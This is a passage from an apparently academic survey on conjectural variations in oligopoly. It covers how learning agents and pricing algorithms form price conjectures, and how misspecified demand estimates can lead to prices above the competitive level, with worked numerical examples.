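The profits in the table could also be the payoffs when firms choose their conjectures deliberately. Suppose two firms each choose a conjecture, learn each other's choice and then produce the outputs that the conjectures imply. If the only options are 0 and −0.38, a firm earns more with −0.38 whatever its rival chooses. Both therefore choose −0.38, and each earns 692 instead of the 759 it would earn if both chose 0.

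Kalashnikov, Kalashnykova and Flores Muñiz (2023), in *On the Consistency of Conjectural Variations*, analyse a two-stage game of this kind for any number of firms with rising marginal costs. In the first stage, each firm chooses how far it will expect the price to fall when it adds a unit. The paper shows that if these choices form a Nash equilibrium, the conjectures are consistent. The converse also requires that marginal cost be linear and that demand either be concave or have a slope that doesn't change too quickly. Without such assumptions, the first stage may have no Nash equilibrium, since firms can choose conjectures of any size.

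Kalashnikov and colleagues see this result as a solid justification for consistent conjectures. Dixon and Somma prove a similar result for two firms. But they treat the game as a fiction that helps them analyse selection, because the firms in their economy never choose a conjecture.

A privately held belief is a poor strategic tool because the rival can't see it. Suppose firm 2 is a Cournot firm that expects to face another Cournot firm, so it produces 22.5. If firm 1 secretly adopts r = −0.38, it produces 25.8 and earns 743, less than the 759 it would have earned with r = 0. The belief raises firm 1's profit only if firm 2 knows about it and therefore produces less.

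Even a public announcement might not work, because firm 1 can change its mind. If firm 2 believes the announcement and produces 21.2, firm 1 earns 771 by acting on r = −0.38. But it could earn 788 by dropping the belief and producing 22.9, its best response to 21.2. A rival that foresees this has no reason to cut its output. A conjecture can therefore work as a commitment only if it is visible and hard to abandon. A firm may find it easier to commit to a rule for what it will sell than to a conjecture.

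### Supply functions and pricing algorithms

In some markets, firms commit to a supply function, which sets how much they will sell at each price. Generators in an electricity auction, for example, may offer more power at higher prices. Two firms can submit supply functions at the same time, without seeing each other's, and their sales will still respond to each other through the price. The objection's second premise then no longer applies, because a firm can react to its rival's output without seeing it.

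Suppose each firm in the original sellers' example commits to selling 8 + P units at a price of P. The market clears at a price of 28, with each firm selling 36 units. If firm 1 sells one more unit, the price falls by 1/2 and firm 2's rule reduces its sales by 1/2 unit, so firm 1 would be correct to believe that r = −1/2. Given firm 2's rule, no other quantity is more profitable for firm 1, so the rules form a Nash equilibrium. The outcome is the same as in the static model with r = −1/2, but neither firm holds a mistaken belief.

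Menezes and Quiggin prove this equivalence for two identical firms with linear demand and linear marginal cost. If each rule raises sales by k units when the price rises by 1, then in the sellers' example

r = −k/(1 + k)

A fixed quantity has k = 0 and gives Cournot's conjecture, while a very large k brings r close to −1. Menezes and Quiggin state that this method can represent any conjectural variations equilibrium. But a positive r requires a negative k, and they consider only rules where k is zero or more. For the cartel's r of 1, k would have to be −1/2, so each firm would commit to selling more when the price falls. Supply functions are therefore a more natural defence of negative conjectures than of positive ones.

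The slope k still needs an explanation. Klemperer and Meyer showed in 1989 that if firms can commit to any supply function and know demand exactly, Nash equilibria can support almost any outcome. They narrowed the possibilities by assuming that firms must choose their supply functions before they know how strong demand will be, so each function has to be optimal at every level of demand. If demand and marginal cost are linear and demand can vary without limit, only one equilibrium remains.

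In the rising-cost example, each firm sells 0.618(P − 10) units in this equilibrium. Since k is 0.618, r is −0.38, the same as the consistent conjecture. Menezes and Quiggin show that this match holds generally in their model. As demand varies, each firm's most profitable output follows a line, which in this equilibrium is the same as the rule its rival expects it to follow. Cournot firms in the same example lack this property, because each treats its rival's output as fixed, yet when demand changes, both raise their output by half a unit for each unit the price rises.

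The result gives consistent conjectures a firmer basis than the other replies do, but only in markets where firms commit to such rules before they know demand. Menezes and Quiggin also consider firms that observe demand first. The slope k is then an assumption about how competitive the market is, and is as much a free parameter as r was.

Sellers that use pricing software also have response rules. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study online retailers, some of which can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, firms choose algorithms instead of prices, and even simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

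The earlier price-setting example shows how this can happen. When both firms set their prices at the same time, each charges 22 and earns 1,440. Now suppose firm 1 sets its price once a week, and firm 2's software then calculates firm 2's most profitable price, which rises by 0.3 for each unit that firm 1 raises its price. Firm 1 takes this into account and charges 23.3, while firm 2 charges 22.4. Their profits rise to about 1,454 and 1,536, respectively. Firm 1's conjecture of 0.3 is slightly below the consistent value of one third because firm 2 moves last and expects no further response. Firm 1 can check its conjecture against its records, since firm 2's price changes whenever firm 1's does.

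## Learning a price conjecture from observed prices

A firm that competes with pricing software can look up how its rival responded to each of its past prices. A buyer in an anonymous market sees only the market price, which also depends on trades the buyer doesn't know about. The buyer can still compare each price with the one it expected and revise its conjecture when they differ.

### Correcting a conjecture after each error

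Wellman and Hu gave their simulated agents simple rules for these revisions. A price taker expects some price p̂ whatever quantity it buys. After seeing the actual price P, it moves its expectation part of the way towards it:

new p̂ = p̂ + γ(P − p̂)

The correction rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is one half, a price taker that expected 8 and paid 7 will expect 7.5 next time.

A strategic agent expects a price of α + βx, and its prediction error is P − (α + βx). It corrects both numbers in proportion to this error:

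new α = α + γ₁ × error

new β = β + γ₂ × error

Suppose a buyer believes that the price is 4 + x when it buys x units. It buys 3 units and pays 7.4 instead of the 7 it expected. With both learning rates at 0.1, its new conjecture is 4.04 + 1.04x. It raises both the intercept and the slope because it cannot tell from a single price which was too low.

When the error is zero, neither number changes, so every fulfilled conjecture is a resting point for this rule, even one with the wrong slope. In what is known as self-fulfilling bias, the agent's belief determines how much it buys, its purchase helps determine the price, and the price then matches the agent's prediction.

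The rule also preserves part of the agent's initial belief. If the two rates are equal, α and β always change by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. For a buyer that starts with 4 + x, α will exceed β by 3 however many prices the buyer sees.

### One learner and one price taker

Suppose again that buyer 1 is strategic and buyer 2 is a price taker. Buyer 2 buys half a unit less for each unit buyer 1 adds, so once both have settled, the price is 6 + x₁/2 and buyer 1's surplus is 6x₁ − x₁². The correct slope for buyer 1 to conjecture is therefore 0.5, which is also the most profitable. Buyer 1 gains from acting strategically only if its conjectured slope is between 0 and 1.5.

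The slope buyer 1 learns depends on where it starts. Suppose both buyers have been price takers, each buying 4 units at a price of 8. Buyer 1 then adopts a slope and chooses α so that it still expects to pay 8 if it buys 4 units. Buyer 1's correction rates are both 0.1, and buyer 2's is 0.5.

| Buyer 1's starting slope | Final slope | Buyer 1's units | Price | Buyer 1's surplus | Buyer 2's surplus |
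|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 3.49 | 7.74 | 8.76 | 9.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 7.07 | 8.27 | 12.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 1.07 | 6.53 | 5.26 | 14.9 |

Buyer 1 gains from its model only if the starting slope is between 0 and 1.1. If the slope starts above 0.5, learning makes it worse. With a starting slope of 1, buyer 1 first cuts its purchases to 2.67 units and pays 6.67, exactly as it expected. Buyer 2 had expected to pay 8, so it now buys more, and the price rises to 7.33. Buyer 1 should conclude that cutting back lowers the price by less than it thought, so its slope is too steep. But the learning rule raises the slope, β, whenever the price is higher than expected, so the slope gets even steeper.

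Buyer 2 benefits because buyer 1's restraint lowers the price for both. In the last row, buyer 1's attempt to use its market power nearly doubles buyer 2's surplus and cuts buyer 1's own surplus by a third. If the price equals the suppliers' marginal cost, their surplus falls from 32 to 28.1 when buyer 1 has the correct slope, and to 21.3 in the last row.

Learning can also fail to converge. If buyer 1 starts with the correct slope of 0.5 but has correction rates of one half, it overcorrects each error and the errors grow. By the fourth round its slope is −0.35, so it expects a large bulk discount and tries to buy 22 units, which drives the price to about 27. With a slope of −0.5 or less, it would want to buy an unlimited amount.

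### The simulated economy

In Wellman and Hu's simulation, five price takers and one strategic learner traded three goods. The agents had logarithmic utilities, so the more of a good an agent had, the less it valued another unit. All correction rates were one half. The learner did better than it would have as a price taker only if its initial slope was below about 0.03.

This threshold depends on the units and on how much the agents trade, so it isn't comparable with the 1.1 in the buyers' example. In both cases, though, an agent that starts by greatly overestimating its price impact ends up worse off than if it had ignored that impact. The system reliably converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but Wellman and Hu also report cases in which markets failed to clear. An economy of this kind has no outside suppliers to absorb a jump in demand, so if some agents plan to buy more of a good than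 others plan to sell, some of those plans must fail.

The learner's restraint can help or hurt the other agents. If the learner buys less of a good, the good's price falls, which helps other buyers and hurts sellers.

### Full knowledge and partial models

Wellman and Hu's Theorem 4 states that a strategic agent cannot do worse than a price taker if it fully knows the others' demand. Such an agent can calculate the price that would follow from any trade, including the trade it would make as a price taker, which would lead to the competitive price. It will choose a different trade only if that is at least as good. In the buyers' example, an agent that knows the price will be 6 + x₁/2 can calculate that buying 4 units would give it a surplus of 8 and buying 3 would give it 9.

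An agent with a partial model has the same options but can misjudge them. Suppose buyer 1 has settled on a slope of 2. It buys 1.71 units at a price of 6.86 and believes that x units would cost 3.43 + 2x each. It therefore expects 4 units to cost 11.43 each and leave it with a loss of 5.7. They would actually cost 8 each once buyer 2 had adjusted, giving buyer 1 a surplus of 8, but buyer 1 never finds this out because it never buys 4 units.

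### Why more data may not correct the slope

Buyer 1 could instead fit a line through all its past purchases and prices. But estimating the slope requires observations at different quantities, and Buyer 1's purchases barely vary once they settle down.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show how serious this problem is. Their decision maker chooses a number x in each period and observes an outcome

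y = α + βx + noise

The outcome might be the price a buyer pays or the sales that follow an advertising campaign. The decision maker knows that the relationship is a straight line, considers every value of α and β possible, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let V be the precision of its slope estimate, defined as one divided by the variance. After each observation,

new V = V + κD²

where D is the difference between the latest choice and the average of earlier ones, and κ is a number that approaches 1. Choosing the average again adds nothing to V. As beliefs settle, the choices vary less, and because D is squared, the information they provide falls even faster. The total information therefore stays finite, and the slope estimate settles on a wrong value. Kaji and colleagues prove that this happens with probability one for almost all true values of α and β that meet their conditions.

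The main condition is that the decision maker's choice must change when its beliefs change in ways that its current data cannot test. A strategic buyer meets this condition. If it buys 3 units, the conjectures 6 + x/2 and 4.5 + x both predict a price of 7.5, but the best purchase is 3 units under the first and 2.5 under the second. A decision maker that always aims for the same predicted outcome does not meet the condition, and it may well learn the true slope.

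These results apply, among others, to decision makers that consider only the current period's payoff. One that cares about the future has a reason to experiment, since a better slope estimate would improve its later choices. But Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) find in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* that if it discounts future payoffs at all, its best policy still leads to a wrong slope estimate under similar conditions. Once its beliefs are fairly precise, it gains too little from further experiments to keep varying its choices enough to learn the correct slope.

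The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but Kaji and colleagues simulated a seller with a true demand slope of −1. When the seller's initial estimate was −1.5, the median estimate after 1,000 periods was −1.57. When the initial estimate was −0.5, the median was −0.66.

Kaji and colleagues assume that the decision maker learns alone in an environment that doesn't change, but they note that competitors' actions, outside data or natural variation could alter the conclusion. For instance, a buyer whose needs change from week to week would vary its purchases without meaning to experiment.

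### Deliberate experiments

Some learning agents experiment whether or not it looks worthwhile. In Vidal and Durfee's simulated market, the simplest agents at first choose all their actions at random. The probability of a random choice then falls by a constant factor at each step to a fixed minimum, so the agents never stop experimenting.

The price response a buyer measures in an experiment depends on how long the experiment lasts. Suppose buyer 1 has settled on a slope of 2 and buys one extra unit as a test, expecting the price to rise by 2. The price rises by 1 before buyer 2 reacts, but the rise shrinks to 0.5 once buyer 2 has adjusted. Acting on either measured slope would eventually raise buyer 1's surplus, but 0.5 would raise it more.

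Buyer 1 also needs a better learning rule to benefit from the test, because Wellman and Hu's rule with equal correction rates would leave the difference between α and β unchanged whatever the result. Buyer 1 would have to compare the prices it paid at different quantities, for example by regression.

Financial traders face the same problem when their orders move the price of a security. In *Adaptive Execution*, Park and Van Roy (2012) begin with a trader who estimates their price impact by least squares and then trades as if the estimate were correct. If the estimate is too high, the trader trades less and so gets less information to correct it. A buyer whose conjectured slope is too steep has a similar problem.

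Park and Van Roy solve this problem by biasing the trader's estimates of its price impact towards zero. The trader is then more likely to underestimate its impact, so it trades more and learns faster. It also revises its estimates only when it has enough data and enough time has passed since the last revision. In simulations, this method did better than plain least squares. Park and Van Roy prove that its expected total shortfall, compared with a trader that knows the true impact, grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time.

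This success comes partly from the setting. Park and Van Roy's trader also responds to changing signals about future returns, so its orders vary even when it isn't trying to learn. The decision maker in Kaji and colleagues' model lacks this kind of variation.

In *Statistical Learning with Sublinear Regret of Propagator Models*, Neuman and Zhang (2023) study a trader that repeatedly sells a holding without knowing how strongly its sales depress the price or how quickly the effect fades. In some episodes the trader follows a fixed schedule designed to measure the impact, and in the others it trades on its latest estimate. If the impact fades smoothly enough, the total shortfall after N episodes is of order N^(3/4), so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

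The two guarantees are compatible with the finding that an optimal policy never learns the true slope. A policy with a vanishing average shortfall is optimal for an infinitely patient trader, because early losses don't affect a long-run average. A trader who discounts the future does count those losses, and so would stop experimenting sooner. Both guarantees assume that prices always respond to trades in the same way, but in a real market other traders may be learning too.

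### When several traders learn at once

Wellman and Hu saw their simulated markets converge but did not establish when learning converges in general. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, survey later work on learning agents and conclude that such agents can reach an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on the game. Learning is known to converge in some types of game, including potential games, in which a single function describes every player's incentives.

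The buyers' example is a potential game because each buyer's purchases affect the other's marginal surplus equally. If each buyer keeps adjusting its purchases slightly in the direction that raises its own surplus, both reach the Nash quantity of 3 units. To find that direction, a buyer must know how a slightly different purchase would have changed its surplus. Bichler and colleagues call this information gradient feedback. They regard bandit feedback, in which a trader sees only the payoff from its actual choice, as more realistic for pricing. According to *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), even sellers that fit demand curves to their own data can converge if their own prices affect their sales strongly enough compared with rivals' prices.

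Traders' beliefs can converge without being correct. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) shows that if adaptive learning converges, it ends in a self-confirming equilibrium, where beliefs about untried actions may be wrong. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (2020) proves that beliefs and strategies converge with probability one in a model where players update by Bayes' rule, but they reach the equilibrium of fully informed players only under further conditions. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022) works out when these limits are stable, meaning that learning returns to them after a disturbance.

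### Learning with outside estimates of price impact

*Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* gives traders more information than Wellman and Hu did. In each round, they choose a schedule of purchases and sales over T trading times. If X_t is the traders' total net purchases at time t, including orders from outside traders, the price is

p_t = w_t + μX_t, where w_t = w_{t−1} + λX_t

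The coefficient λ measures permanent price impact, which carries over to later prices, and μ measures temporary impact, which affects only the current price. Each trader has some private information, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

This equilibrium can be inefficient. The paper measures the inefficiency by the price of anarchy, the highest total utility the strategic traders could achieve divided by their total utility in equilibrium. This ratio has no upper limit if some traders buy while others sell. If n traders only buy and each must acquire a fixed amount, the ratio compares their total costs instead and is at most of order n²T²γ², where γ is the largest possible value of λ/(λ + 2μ). The bound is therefore lower when temporary impact is large relative to permanent impact.

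To learn the equilibrium, traders don't need to see each other's orders. After each round, a trader sees the path of prices and receives estimates of λ and μ. It can then work out total purchases one step at a time:

X_t = (p_t − p_{t−1} + μX_{t−1})/(λ + μ)

The trader subtracts its own trades from the total to find everyone else's. It can then estimate how a small change in its schedule would have affected its cost, and it adjusts the schedule accordingly.

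The paper proves that if all traders learn this way and their estimates of λ and μ are exact, the strategies they use in the last round get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as the number of rounds R grows. The proof assumes that each trader has a concave value function, a convex set of permitted schedules, and a strategy that changes gradually with the trader's private information. If the estimates contain errors, the guarantee includes an extra term proportional to the average error times (log R)², which disappears only if the average error shrinks faster than 1/(log R)².

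The authors tested the method on a simulated market with two traders, using impact coefficients estimated from Canadian-US dollar exchange rates. After 500 rounds, the learned strategies almost exactly matched the equilibrium. But the simulated traders saw each round's true coefficients, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when coefficient estimates contain errors.

The method avoids self-fulfilling bias because the estimates of price impact come from outside the learning process, but the bias returns if those estimates are persistently wrong. In the buyers' example, there is one trading time and the true value of λ + μ is 1. Suppose both buyers receive an estimate of 0.5 instead. When the price is 6.86, each infers that total purchases are 13.7 units, twice the true amount. Each also believes that one more unit would raise the price by 0.5, so both settle at 3.43 units. This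 is the conjectural equilibrium for a slope of 0.5, and further rounds of learning won't move them towards the Nash quantity of 3.

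## Conjectures produced by biased demand estimates

Sellers can also bias their demand estimates by using their own prices and sales but not their rivals' prices. They may then price as if they expected rivals to follow their price changes, even if they have never thought about their rivals.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and seller i sells 10 − 2p_i + p_j units when it charges p_i and its rival charges p_j. If seller i takes the rival's price as given, its best price is (10 + p_j)/4. At the Nash equilibrium both charge 10/3, or about 3.33, and earn 22.2 each. Their joint revenue would be highest if both charged 5, and each would then earn 25.

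### Demand curves that leave out rivals

Kirman studied sellers of this kind in *Learning by Firms about Demand Conditions* (1975). Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) built on this work in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. Each seller fits a straight demand line to its own past prices and sales, as a monopolist would. It charges the price that maximizes revenue on that line, adds the new price and sales to its data, and repeats.

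Suppose the two sellers start with this history:

| Period | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's sales | Seller 2's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Both sellers use least squares to estimate the line 12 − 1.5p, on which the best price is 4. When both charge 4, each sells 6 units, as the line predicts. The new observation therefore leaves the estimate unchanged, and both sellers keep charging 4. Either could raise its revenue from 24 to 24.5 by charging 3.5, but neither tries because 4 is the best price according to its estimate.

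The estimated slope is −1.5 instead of −2 because the sellers' prices tended to be high at the same time. Let A be how much higher the rival's price was, on average, when a seller's own price was one unit higher. In this history, A is 0.5 for both sellers. The estimated slope is −2 + A, and the two sellers can settle at a shared price of 10/(3 − A). If their past prices varied equally, A can range from −1 to 1, so the sellers can settle at any price from 2.5 to 5.

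Cooper and colleagues also found settings in which prices converge to the Nash equilibrium or to the joint optimum. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the proof of many resting points starts from each target price and constructs a three-period history for it. This shows which prices can persist, but not which ones sellers would reach from ordinary starting conditions.

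### Local price experiments

Bar Light and Wenyu Wang, in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that keep experimenting. Each seller divides time into batches and does three things in each batch:

1. It keeps a focal price p̂_i for the whole batch and charges p̂_i + δZ_i in each period. Z_i is a random number, such as 1 or −1, and δ sets the size of the experiment.
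2. It regresses its sales on its own price and on any rivals' prices it can see, using only data from this batch.
3. It works out the best price on the fitted line, holding the rivals' prices it sees at their averages. It then moves its focal price towards this target, either part of the way or all the way.

Over time the batches get longer and the experiments smaller. The sellers don't know the true demand curve and never see each other's sales.

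Suppose both sellers have a focal price of 4, test prices of 3.9 and 4.1, and see only their own prices. Each tests the two prices equally often, but they charge the same price in three periods out of four. When seller 1 charges 4.1, seller 2's average price is 4.05, and seller 1 sells 5.85 units on average. When seller 1 charges 3.9, seller 2's average price is 3.95, and seller 1 sells 6.15 units on average. Seller 1 concludes that raising its price by 0.2 reduces its sales by 0.3 units, a slope of −1.5. Its sales would have fallen by 0.4 units if seller 2's price had stayed the same.

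Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. The regression leaves out a variable that affects sales and moves with the seller's own price, so the estimated effect of the seller's price includes part of that variable's effect. More data from the same experiments would make the estimate of −1.5 more precise but would not bring it closer to −2.

### The conjecture matrix

For any number of sellers, let d_ii be the effect of seller i's own price on its sales and d_ij the effect of seller j's price. For small experiments, seller i's sales change by approximately

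δ(d_ii Z_i + Σ_j d_ij Z_j) + noise

where the sum runs over its rivals. A regression on one variable estimates the slope as the covariance of sales with the seller's own price, divided by the variance of that price. The noise is unrelated to the experiments, so it drops out in large samples. If all sellers use the same δ and seller i sees only its own price, its estimated slope is

d_ii + Σ_j d_ij Cov(Z_i, Z_j)/Var(Z_i)

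Now compare a seller that knows the true demand curve but expects seller j to raise its price by A_ij for each unit it adds to its own. This seller expects its sales to change by d_ii + Σ_j d_ij A_ij. The two slopes are the same if

A_ij = Cov(Z_i, Z_j)/Var(Z_i)

These numbers form the conjecture matrix, with a row for each seller and zeros on the diagonal. Seller i's price is at rest when

sales_i + p_i(d_ii + Σ_j A_ij d_ij) = 0

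This is the first-order condition of a seller with conjectural variations, although no seller in the model holds a belief about its rivals. For the two sellers in the example, it becomes 10 − p + p(−2 + A) = 0, which again gives a price of 10/(3 − A).

| A | Estimated slope | Price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 24 |
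| 1 | −1 | 5 | 25 |

The conjectures in this table are fulfilled, because each seller correctly predicts its average sales at the price it charges, but they need not be consistent. At A = 0.5, seller 2's target price is (10 + p₁)/3.5 once its own price has settled. If seller 1 permanently raised its price by 1, seller 2 would therefore raise its own by about 0.29, but seller 1 acts as if the response were 0.5. The value of A depends on when the sellers run their experiments, so it need not match how they would respond to each other.

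The matrix also need not be symmetric. If Z₁ has twice the variance of Z₂, A₁₂ is half of A₂₁. The seller that varies its price more has the smaller bias, because its rival's price accounts for less of the variation it observes.

Sellers' experiments can be correlated without an agreement between them. Light and Wang suggest that sellers may use the same repricing software, face the same platform limits on how often they can update prices, or join the same holiday sale. Suppose a shared system is in one of two states equally often, and each seller tests its higher price 85% of the time in one state and 15% of the time in the other. If the sellers choose independently within each state, A is 0.49.

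The bias would remain even if the seller fitted a more flexible model than a straight line to the same data. A seller that cannot see some rivals' prices can at most learn its average sales at each of its own prices, and those averages include the effect of rivals' price changes that tend to accompany its own.

### When prices converge, and how fast

Light and Wang prove that if all sellers follow this procedure, the expected distance between their focal prices and the equilibrium for the matrix A goes to zero. The theorem has four main conditions:

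- Any price that satisfies the first-order condition is the seller's best price given its conjectures.
- The variances and covariances of the experiments settle down as the batches grow, and a seller can statistically separate the effects of the prices it sees. The slope it learns must also stay negative.
- All sellers' experiments shrink at the same rate, and slowly enough for the longer batches to outweigh the noise in sales.
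- Each seller's target price doesn't react too strongly to current prices.

With linear demand and no negative conjectures, the last condition is that, for every seller i,

Σ_j (1 + 3A_ij)d_ij < 2|d_ii|

In the example, the condition becomes 1 + 3A < 4, so A must be below 1. The joint-revenue price of 5 corresponds to A = 1, which the guarantee just excludes. At A = 1, seller 1's target is 5 + (p₂ − p₁)/2. If the sellers charge 4 and 6 and move all the way to their targets, they swap prices after every batch, and the average stays at 5. If they move only halfway, both reach 5 after one batch. The condition is sufficient but not necessary because it has to cover sellers that move all the way.

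With curved demand, the slope also changes as prices move, which can make targets less stable. Light and Wang check the logit model, in which each customer buys from one seller or not at all. If all conjectures are zero and customers are equally sensitive to every seller's price, the stability condition holds if every seller's market share stays below 60%. When the condition fails, prices may cycle or have several resting points. But each seller still raises its price when the marginal revenue implied by its row of the matrix is positive and lowers it when negative, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

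Large experiments measure the slope of a curved demand function over too wide a range, while small ones make the effect of price hard to distinguish from noise. For a batch of I periods, the best experiment size δ is proportional to I^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. If the batches grow geometrically but not too fast, the mean squared price error after T periods is of order T^(−1/2), again up to logarithms. The typical error is then of order T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many periods. This matches the best known rate for related problems in which players see only the payoffs from their actual choices.

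### Seeing some or all of the rivals' prices

If sellers see all their rivals' prices, they can include them in their regressions. Each seller then estimates the effect of its own price with the others held constant, so its row of the conjecture matrix is zero and the bias disappears. Prices converge to the Nash equilibrium even if the experiments are correlated, provided the correlation isn't perfect, because no regression could separate the effects of two prices that always moved together. If sellers don't see each other's prices, independent experiments also lead to the Nash equilibrium. Cov(Z_i, Z_j) is then zero, so changes in rivals' prices add noise to the estimates but don't bias them.

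Seeing some rivals' prices can push prices below the Nash level. In an example from Light and Wang, three small sellers see the price of one major seller but not each other's, while the major seller sees all prices. The small sellers' experiments have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and about 0.45 with the major seller's. Following the major seller would by itself give two small sellers a correlation of 0.45², or about 0.2. Since the actual correlation is only 0.1, one small seller's price tends to be low when another's is high, once the regression has accounted for the major seller's price. The conjecture between any two small sellers is

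(0.1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −1/8

even though every pair of experiments is positively correlated.

If each of the four sellers sells 10 − 2p_i units plus a third of the sum of its rivals' prices, the Nash price is again 3.33.

| What sellers see | Small sellers' price | Major seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own prices | 3.62 | 3.83 |
| Small sellers see the major seller, which sees everyone | 3.25 | 3.31 |
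| All prices | 3.33 | 3.33 |

More information therefore doesn't move prices steadily towards the Nash equilibrium. Buyers in this market are worse off if the small sellers start watching each other.

A seller also doesn't necessarily gain from seeing its rival's price. In the two-seller example, suppose seller 2 sees seller 1's price but seller 1 sees only its own. Seller 1 then earns 22.32 if its conjecture is 0.25 and 22.19 if it is 0.5, compared with 22.22 at the Nash equilibrium. The best value is 0.25 because seller 2 raises its price by a quarter of any lasting increase in seller 1's. With a bias of that size, seller 1 prices like a leader that correctly foresees its rival's response. But it could choose this bias only if it knew the demand curve and how its experiments were correlated with its rival's, in which case it wouldn't need to experiment.

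### Independent exploration that becomes correlated

In Light and Wang's model, sellers need correlated experiments to end up above the Nash price. Baek and colleagues show that prices can also end up above it if sellers experiment independently at first and then stop. Their identical sellers charge independent random prices for an initial period, perhaps because managers once set prices by hand. From then on, each seller fits a demand line to its entire history of prices and sales and charges the best price on that line.

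Suppose the two sellers in the example first explore around a price of 2. Their prices are uncorrelated, so both estimate the slope correctly as −2 and raise their price to the best response to 2, which is 3. Their data now contain many periods with both prices near 2, followed by periods with both near 3. The two prices are now correlated, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is. Both sellers raise their prices again, which strengthens the correlation.

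Baek and colleagues prove that this pattern sustains itself. Once every seller's price is above the average of its own past prices, no seller can be the first to fall below its average. The same holds in reverse when all prices are below their averages. Shared decreases also create a positive correlation, so sellers that start high stop cutting their prices before they reach the Nash price.

The proof applies when every seller's average exploration price is above its best response to the average of its rivals' exploration prices, or when every seller's is below it. In the example, averages of 4 and 4.5 meet the first condition and averages of 2 and 2.5 meet the second. Averages of 3.4 and 5 meet neither, although both are above the Nash price, because 3.4 is below 3.75, the best response to 5. Prices stay above the Nash level throughout under the first condition and rise above it after a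 while under the second. These results hold in the limit as both phases become very long.

If all sellers explore around the same price s, theory also predicts how high prices go. As the exploration noise becomes very small and the pricing phase very long, there are three cases:

- If s lies between the Nash price and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint revenue, prices stay at s.
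- If s is below the Nash price, prices rise to the monopoly price.
- If s is above the monopoly price, prices fall to the monopoly price.

When the model's upper limit on prices is below the monopoly price, that limit takes its place.

The formula 10/(3 − A) helps explain these cases. Two sellers that start at 4 stop moving once A reaches 0.5. If prices varied very little during exploration, a tiny shared movement is enough to raise A that far, so prices hardly change. Sellers that start at 2 would need a negative A to stop there, but their shared increases make A positive, so prices keep rising until A approaches 1 and the price approaches 5. More variation during exploration gives each seller more data in which its own price moved independently, which keeps A lower and final prices closer to the Nash level.

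Near the boundary between these cases, chance affects where prices end up. Baek and colleagues simulated a market that matches the example apart from its units. The sellers tried prices around 3.3, just below the Nash price in those units, for 100 periods and then set prices using their estimates for the next 9,900. Prices stayed near the Nash level in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and ended up close to the monopoly price in the rest.

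How often real markets meet the starting conditions depends on how similar sellers' early prices are. With two sellers, the conditions cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices. With more sellers, the probability of meeting the conditions stays above a quarter if they all explore within a common price band. If each seller picks its average independently from the whole range, the probability shrinks exponentially as the number of sellers grows.

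### A simulated rental market

Baek and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a simulation of apartment rentals in Greater Boston, using demand estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024). The simulated market had 801 representative rentals with differing characteristics, each priced by a separate firm, and 920 representative households with differing tastes and sensitivity to rent. Baek and colleagues set each rental's cost so that the observed rents were the Nash equilibrium. For the middle half of the rentals, the monopoly rent was about 24% to 26% higher than the observed rent.

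Each firm tested random rents for 50 periods, then followed its own estimates for 450. The average test rent ranged from 20% below the observed level to 30% above it. Final rents were closest to the Nash level when firms had tested rents near it, and were higher when they had tested rents well above or below it. For most average test rents, the median rental ended up above its Nash rent. So did the rental at the 10th percentile, except when firms had tested rents near the Nash level. In a second set of runs, which varied the length of both phases, most rents were already above the Nash level after firms had followed their estimates for five periods.

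The simulation shows that the effect doesn't require identical sellers, linear demand or a very long time. The calibration assumes that Boston landlords charge no more than the Nash rent, so the simulation is not evidence that they charge more. The simulation also treats every rental as a separate firm that ignores all other rents when it estimates demand.

### What separates the results

Independent experiments prevent bias in Light and Wang's model but not in Baek and colleagues', because the sellers learn from different data. Light and Wang's sellers use only the latest batch, in which the focal price doesn't change, so all the price variation in the regression comes from experiments. Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting and keep their entire history, so their own repricing creates much of the variation they learn from. That repricing is correlated across sellers because each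 responds to market conditions that its rivals' prices help create.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study an intermediate case. Their sellers also use their entire history, but they add an independent random amount to the price in every period. If the variance of these random amounts stays constant, they eventually outweigh the correlated changes from repricing, so A goes to zero and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. Their proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the bias, but in their simulations prices converged even when the experiments fell short of this requirement by a factor of 10 to 100.

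If the random amounts shrink over time, each seller's average price still converges, but the limit depends on chance. With two sellers, the range of possible limits is then the same as in Cooper and colleagues' model. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, most runs ended above the Nash price when both sellers shrank the random amounts at the same rate. When one seller shrank them much more slowly than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price, and none came close to the monopoly price.

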